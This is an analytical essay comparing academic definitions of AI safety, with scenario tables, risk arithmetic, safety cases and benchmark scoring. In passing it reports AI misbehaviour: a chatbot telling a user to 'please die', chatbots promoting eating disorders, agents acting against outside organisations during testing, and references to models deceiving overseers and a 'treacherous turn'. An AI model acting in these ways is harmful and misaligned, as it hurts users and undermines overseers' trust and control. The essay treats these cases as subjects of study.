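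## Competing proposals for what AI safety should cover

Researchers' proposals for what "AI safety" should cover range from every harm that AI can cause to human extinction alone. A questionnaire about how people use the phrase could not settle which proposal is right. Some proposals define a field of research and others define a condition that a system can meet, so two that seem to conflict can both be right.

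### Six scenarios and five scopes

Habli and McDermid, who asked in 2024 whether safety engineers could take on intangible harms, tried out possible answers on six scenarios:

- A. A generative AI system spreads fake news, and people lose confidence in independent regulators.
- B. A system that advises courts on sentencing makes racially biased recommendations.
- C. A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes.
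- D. A system that advises doctors weakens trust in the doctors' own judgement.
- E. A health-screening system performs at least as well as current services, but less well for patients with dark skin.
- F. AI-generated content on social media undermines confidence in election results.

One comparison covers five scopes for AI safety. The broad scope includes ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms. The traditional scope includes only physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property and the environment. The other three keep this list of harms but include more of their causes. Under the refined scope, a problem such as unequal treatment counts if it results in a traditional harm. Under direct causation, a harm outside the list, such as lost trust, counts if it directly causes a traditional one. Under the comprehensive scope, such a harm can count even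 if it contributes only indirectly to a traditional one.

| Scenario | Broad | Traditional | Refined | Direct causation | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fake news about regulators | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| B. Biased sentencing | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| C. Misread stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. Less trust in doctors | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Unequal screening | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
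| F. Doubts about an election | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The traditional scope surprisingly leaves out the screening system, even though a missed disease is a physical harm. Habli and McDermid do not explain why, but it is possibly because the system is no worse overall than existing services. Suppose 100 of the people screened have the disease, ten with dark skin and 90 with lighter skin. The existing service finds 80 per cent of cases in each group. The new system finds 90 per cent of cases in people with lighter skin and 60 per cent in people with dark skin.

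| Patients with the disease | Missed by the existing service | Missed by the new system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with lighter skin | 18 | 9 |
| 10 with dark skin | 2 | 4 |
| All 100 | 20 | 13 |

An engineer who counted only the total would call the new system safer, even though it misses twice as many cases among patients with dark skin. HSE also considers whether a risk falls unfairly on vulnerable people, so the refined scope is closer to existing practice than it may appear.

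Habli and McDermid favour the comprehensive scope because they think the broad scope might overwhelm existing safety methods and the traditional one neglects too much. Under the comprehensive scope, fake news about a regulator concerns safety engineers if it makes people stop believing warnings about dangerous medicines, but it is not itself a harm they must prevent.

They are less sure about biased sentencing and the election, because they find the direct impact harder to establish. That is reasonable for the election, but a biased sentence immediately affects an identifiable person, who stays in prison longer. The difficulty with sentencing is that loss of liberty is not on the traditional list of harms, and looking further for causes does not solve that.

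### Every harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include all six scenarios. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They use *conceptual engineering*, which means working out which concept would serve people best, and do not claim that everyone already uses the phrase this way.

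"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" sets two tests for a good concept of AI safety. The concept should explain why the field's typical research projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes. The paper defines AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and compares this definition with two narrower ones. One covers only catastrophes from future systems, and the other covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

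On the first test, a definition limited to catastrophes fits much of the field's technical work poorly. Researchers who study how a model processes information or reacts to hostile inputs usually experiment on existing models, and their methods apply to mild and severe harms alike. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing such things. A definition limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would seek power, as well as proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

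For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. In the community that uses their own definition, funders choose projects solely by how much harm they expect each one to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent harm. In the other two, good projects lose out because they concern the wrong harm or use the wrong method. For instance, two teams might run similar experiments on an existing model, but only the team that connected its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety.

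Their definition still excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over others, on explaining decisions to people simply because they deserve an explanation, and on using AI to help people flourish. It also separates safety from justice, so preventing a hiring tool from rejecting qualified women counts as AI safety, but compensating women it has already rejected does not. Research that questions whether an outcome is harmful often falls outside the field too, because safety research usually assumes that it is.

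In their argument from the imagined communities, Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the community with the broad definition also chooses its projects well, but a definition cannot make funders choose well. And a narrow field leaves bias unaddressed only if no other field deals with it. Their best reply is that names affect who gets money and whom governments ask for advice. That reply was strong in 2023, when governments were founding AI safety institutes, but it is weaker now that Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

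They also consider the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would have to compete on its merits and would win if it prevented more harm, though they suspect it would not. But judging those merits requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a project would reduce the yearly risk of human extinction by 1 per cent. If the risk is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths a year, the project would prevent 80 of them. If the risk is one in 1,000, it would prevent 80,000. A project that saved 1,000 lives a year by reducing medical errors would prevent more deaths than the extinction project in the first case and far fewer in the second. A broad definition requires funders to make this comparison but does not help them make it.

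### Freedom from unacceptable risk

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This describes a condition of a system in use, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a field of research, so one could accept both. For example, research to make an already safe car even safer would belong to their field, though the car meets Habli's definition.

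The main advantage of Habli's definition is the word "unacceptable", which British officials left out of theirs in 2023. Habli says that anyone judging a risk must ask to whom it is acceptable, and "given what else". For example, a surgeon's incision deliberately injures the patient, but the expected benefit can justify it. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help decide which risks are acceptable.

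Habli leaves open which harms count, but he keeps physical harm at the centre, together with damage to psychological health and the environment. He considers discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democracy serious whether or not people call them safety problems, and he thinks engineers should include them in safety work where they are causally relevant. He also warns that a safety measure can itself restrict people's freedom or worsen existing inequality.

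As a result, two people could accept the definition and still disagree about biased sentencing. Habli can answer that engineers have worked for decades with a definition that leaves such judgements open. This worked because standards committees had listed the harms, and regulators such as HSE had set limits for the most serious ones. Nobody has done either for most uses of AI, so his definition still needs an institution to list the harms and set the limits.

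The word "use" is also too narrow, because AI can cause harm during development. Workers who read disturbing text to label training data may suffer before anyone uses the finished model. In 2026, AI agents acted against outside organisations while their developers were still testing them. Habli traces the causes of harm back through the supply chain, but some of these harms occur even if nobody ever uses the product. Saying "development or use" would fix this and match Harding and Kirk-Giannini's scope.

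### Physical and psychological harm

*Risk of What?*, by Fearnley, Habli, McDermid and colleagues, argues for a stricter limit, under which AI safety would cover physical and psychological harm but not systemic harm. It objects that systemic harm is too diffuse for existing methods and that testers cannot detect it by examining a model's outputs. Like Tasioulas and Albergotti, Fearnley and colleagues also fear that "safety" would become too broad a term.

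Proponents of including psychological harm in AI safety base much of their case on social media. As evidence grew that platforms could contribute to depression, addiction and disordered eating, lawmakers began to treat mental health as part of online safety. Britain's Online Safety Act made it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" and without a reasonable excuse. In 2024 Australia banned children under 16 from using social media. These laws show that governments can treat psychological harm as a safety matter, but not that doing so has improved people's health.

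Fearnley and colleagues give examples of how AI might cause similar harm. When a user asked about American households, Google's Gemini told them to "please die". Campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots with prompts about extreme thinness and reported that 23 per cent of the responses promoted eating disorders. A system that works well can also cause harm. Dora, an AI assistant that telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service, could take over the easy consultations, leaving doctors with only the difficult ones and a higher risk of burnout.

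They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes brief frustration. This is a very low threshold, but they point out that a system is unsafe only if the *risk* of harm is unacceptable. To include such harm in a risk assessment, they suggest a *bow-tie diagram*. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures to prevent the event and limit the damage.

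Suppose that the event is an abusive reply from a chatbot, and that better testing has reduced such replies to 120 a year. Of the people who receive one, 80 per cent are briefly upset, 19 per cent are distressed for days, and 1 per cent become seriously ill:

120 × 0.80 = 96 people briefly upset

120 × 0.19 ≈ 23 people distressed for days

120 × 0.01 ≈ 1 person seriously ill

With the low threshold, the assessment includes all 120 people. A regulator could then ignore the 96, set a limit for the 23, and require the company to do more about the one. With a threshold of diagnosable illness, the assessment would include only that one person, and the company might miss a warning that more serious cases were likely.

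The line between psychological and systemic harm is harder to maintain than Fearnley and colleagues suggest. They say that people whom badly designed systems wrongly accused of debt, or sent to prison, have probably suffered psychologically. If distress is enough to make a harm a safety problem, biased sentencing becomes one whenever it upsets a defendant. But the woman in Deepak P.'s example, who never suspects that a hiring program discriminated against her, may feel no distress about it, so a company could make its tool count as safer by hiding how it works.

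They can reply that safety is only one part of ethics. In their scheme, a safe system causes no unacceptable physical or psychological harm, while an ethical system must also avoid social, political and economic wrongs. The secretive hiring tool might be safe but would still be unethical. This distinction makes the terms clear, but it protects applicants only if somebody enforces the ethical requirements as seriously as the safety ones.

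### Safety as a property of whole systems

Some critics focus more on what researchers do in the name of "safety" than on which harms it should cover. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the idea that a system is safe if it does what its developers intend. The paper treats alignment with human values as a *system requirement*, which states what people want a system to do. A *safety requirement* limits the harm that may result whether or not the system does it.

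One of her examples is a self-driving car preparing to turn. The system requirement is to get into the correct lane. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that reached the correct lane by swerving in front of a cyclist could therefore meet the system requirement and still be unsafe.

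Defenders of alignment can answer that nobody intends to endanger cyclists, so a car aligned with everything people value would wait. Khlaaf replies that even good intentions leave hazards that nobody has thought of, so engineers still need a risk assessment and independent oversight. Her reply is convincing for complex systems. The designers of the Mars Polar Lander wanted a gentle landing, but they could not work out from that goal how the signal from the legs would affect the engines. Alignment still matters to safety because engineers cannot rely on a safety requirement that the system does not follow.

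*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI researchers are mistaken to look for safety in a model's scores for bias, robustness or alignment. A good score describes one component under test conditions, not the whole system in use. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two kinds of case, such as harmful and harmless replies. The title recalls *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader criticised car makers for blaming crashes on drivers, which the paper considers a comparable mistake.

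They support this with the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was already working well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, which Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a language model may refuse dangerous requests in a laboratory but cause harm after a company connects it to a hospital's records.

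Kroll and colleagues also argue that a test protects people only if managers must act on a bad result. They point to *site reliability engineering*, the discipline of keeping large internet services running, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, for instance, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, engineers can delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but doing so has some downside for the managers. An AI company could similarly commit to delaying a release after a failed safety test.

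Both papers extend safety beyond physical harm. Khlaaf's severity scale includes discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm, such as a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss the disease on non-white skin. Kroll and colleagues include lost jobs, lost freedom and surveillance. They want researchers to adopt the methods of system safety, which is compatible with most of the proposals above.

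They exclude existential risk from AI safety because they think speculation about future systems distracts from risks in real ones. This does not follow from the rest of their argument. They conclude from past disasters that organisations fail to imagine what could go wrong. Waiting for an accident is also a poor way to learn about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to the dangers of autonomous AI agents, but AISI's use of STPA suggests that safety engineering tools can still help.

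### A separate name for extinction

None of the six scenarios threatens human extinction, so a government could make progress on all of them and do nothing about the danger that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is the best reason for a separate name, such as "existential safety", which people in that community had popularised by 2021. A donor who gives money for existential safety knows that it will not pay for research on stop signs. A separate name also reflects a difference in method, since nobody could learn from an extinction the way engineers learn from accidents.

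Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate field for existential risk, whatever its name. They argue that many possible catastrophes are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. The doubts about an election in scenario F, for example, could grow until people permanently lost the power to choose their government. Researchers who studied only the final stage might overlook what political scientists know about the earlier ones.

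This is a better argument against separate conferences and research teams than against separate names. Aviation safety and nuclear safety have their own names and regulators but share methods such as hazard analysis and safety cases. Also, not every catastrophe is a larger version of a familiar harm. Bostrom's "treacherous turn", for example, would come without smaller cases to study first.

A separate name could also make the work harder to fund, because the work would lose the respectability that Krueger thinks the broader phrase gave it. A minister who is unsure about extinction might pay for "AI safety" but not for "existential safety". The broader name helps researchers in that case, but the minister may not know what the money is for.

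### The proposals applied to the scenarios

The table applies the proposals to the six scenarios. Where a proposal does not mention a scenario, the entry follows from the proposal's definition and examples.

| Scenario | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Habli | Fearnley and colleagues | Khlaaf | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fake news about regulators | Yes | Left open | Only if someone becomes ill or distressed | If it may cause mental or physical harm | No |
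| B. Biased sentencing | Yes | Left open | The distress, but not the injustice | If it may cause mental or physical harm | No |
| C. Misread stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D. Less trust in doctors | Yes | If it may harm patients | If it may harm patients | If it may harm patients | No |
| E. Unequal screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| F. Doubts about an election | Yes | Left open | Only if someone suffers violence or distress | If it may cause mental or physical harm | No |

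Every proposal except existential safety includes unequal screening, which Habli and McDermid placed outside the traditional scope of safety. The proposals differ mainly on biased sentencing and the two cases of misinformation. Kroll and colleagues would include biased sentencing even if it caused no illness or distress, because they count the loss of basic freedoms as a harm.

### Fuller risk assessments and overload

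Supporters of a broad meaning say it leads to better risk assessments, and some evidence from medicine supports this. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are mostly much less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues report that earlier researchers had judged the error acceptable, and that American regulators issued a formal alert only in 2021. People looking for unequal treatment had drawn attention to a physical danger that others had dismissed.

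However, an assessment can include race as a cause of physical harm without treating every injustice as a safety problem. Khlaaf asks assessors to consider race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics whenever they look for hazards. Doing so would identify the faulty oximeter even if the assessment counted only injury and death as harms.

Her method also shows how quickly the work can grow. Assessors describe a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it should work properly, and consider how those conditions might combine to create hazards. Her basic list has 17 areas of application, 19 protected characteristics and eight kinds of people involved, from users to data labellers. The number of combinations is:

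17 × 19 × 8 = 2,584

Assessing a general-purpose model would take about 860 hours at 20 minutes per combination, not counting the time needed to assess its data, software or equipment. Limiting the model to healthcare would leave 152 combinations, or about 50 hours. Much of the workload therefore comes from releasing a model for every possible purpose. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

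A broad meaning of safety creates extra work for analysts that limiting a system's use cannot remove. Analysts who study injuries can use medical records and accident reports. To include the public's loss of trust in regulators, they would also need opinion surveys and a way to separate the model's influence from that of newspapers and politicians. The comprehensive scope reduces this work because analysts need to follow lost trust only as far as it might lead to injury or illness.

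### Safety cases for frontier models

Habli also thinks safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, can make safety claims easier to examine. He and his colleagues have sketched a broader version for ethics. Its main claim is that a system's benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Separate arguments cover benefit, harm and autonomy. Someone who accepts the evidence about injuries can still challenge the claim about fairness.

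The developers of the most capable models have used safety cases more narrowly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and AISI has published sketches and templates. Most of this work concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make weapons or deceiving its overseers.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compared these proposals with established practice. Their main criticism is that the proposals usually start too late, after the developer has finished the model and wants to show that it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. The case for an aircraft's safety, for example, rests on decisions made throughout its development as well as on test results. An AI model's safety case should likewise explain why the developer chose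 its training data and methods, and how those choices reduced the risk.

Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. One template cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the evidence justified the claim. Another proposal treated the developer's organisational culture as relevant only to less capable systems, though a dangerous system would seem to need a careful organisation even more. They warn that such documents could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

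Habli has spent years developing safety cases, so he is not a neutral judge of how others use them. The critique is also based on published proposals, and companies may keep better documents private. But outside readers can check its main point in the proposals, which explicitly focus on deployment decisions.

Little in the critique by Feakins and colleagues suggests that a broader meaning of safety would make safety cases clearer. The faults they describe concern timing and reasoning, and adding discrimination to the list of harms would not correct them. In a broad case, readers could also miss a weak argument about weapons among strong ones about privacy. General-purpose models pose a further problem because, as Habli recognises, their developers often avoid stating the use and setting that a safety case needs.

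### When a safety score misleads

A broad meaning of "safety" also lets researchers call many different tests "safety benchmarks". Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on such tests with measures of their general ability. On many of the tests, the more capable models also scored as safer. A company could therefore train a more capable model in the usual way and present its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

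Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word for a danger of the narrow meaning. They warn that if safety covers only future catastrophes, a company can talk about safety while resisting rules on the products it sells today. Both warnings can be right, since a company can choose whichever meaning suits it.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They defined AI safety almost as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do, so their sample includes tests for bias and offensive language as well as for dangerous knowledge. They found that 170, or 81 per cent, tested only for risks researchers already understood, using methods fixed in advance, and that only two looked for risks nobody had foreseen.

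The scores also omit much of what engineers mean by risk. In 166 benchmarks (79 per cent), the main result was the share of replies that passed or failed, as it was for LaMDA's safety score. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's score for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

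They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a published collection of real conversations to estimate the share of requests. It refused 97.8 per cent of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. About 0.05 per cent of real requests concerned self-harm, and about 0.14 per cent concerned hate or toxicity. The estimates are:

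self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about 11 in a million requests

hate or toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.000069, or about 69 in a million requests

The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated frequency is about six times as high for hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues report a larger difference for violent content, but they seem to have swapped two figures in their table, so that comparison is less reliable.

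The calculation assumes that people's real requests resemble the benchmark's, and that every request the model does not refuse leads to a harmful reply. It also leaves out severity. If a bad reply about self-harm were judged 100 times as serious as a toxic one, self-harm would score 1,100 against 69, and the developer's priorities would be reversed. A company that combined both results into one safety score would have to choose such a weight, since counting every failure equally amounts to a weight of one.
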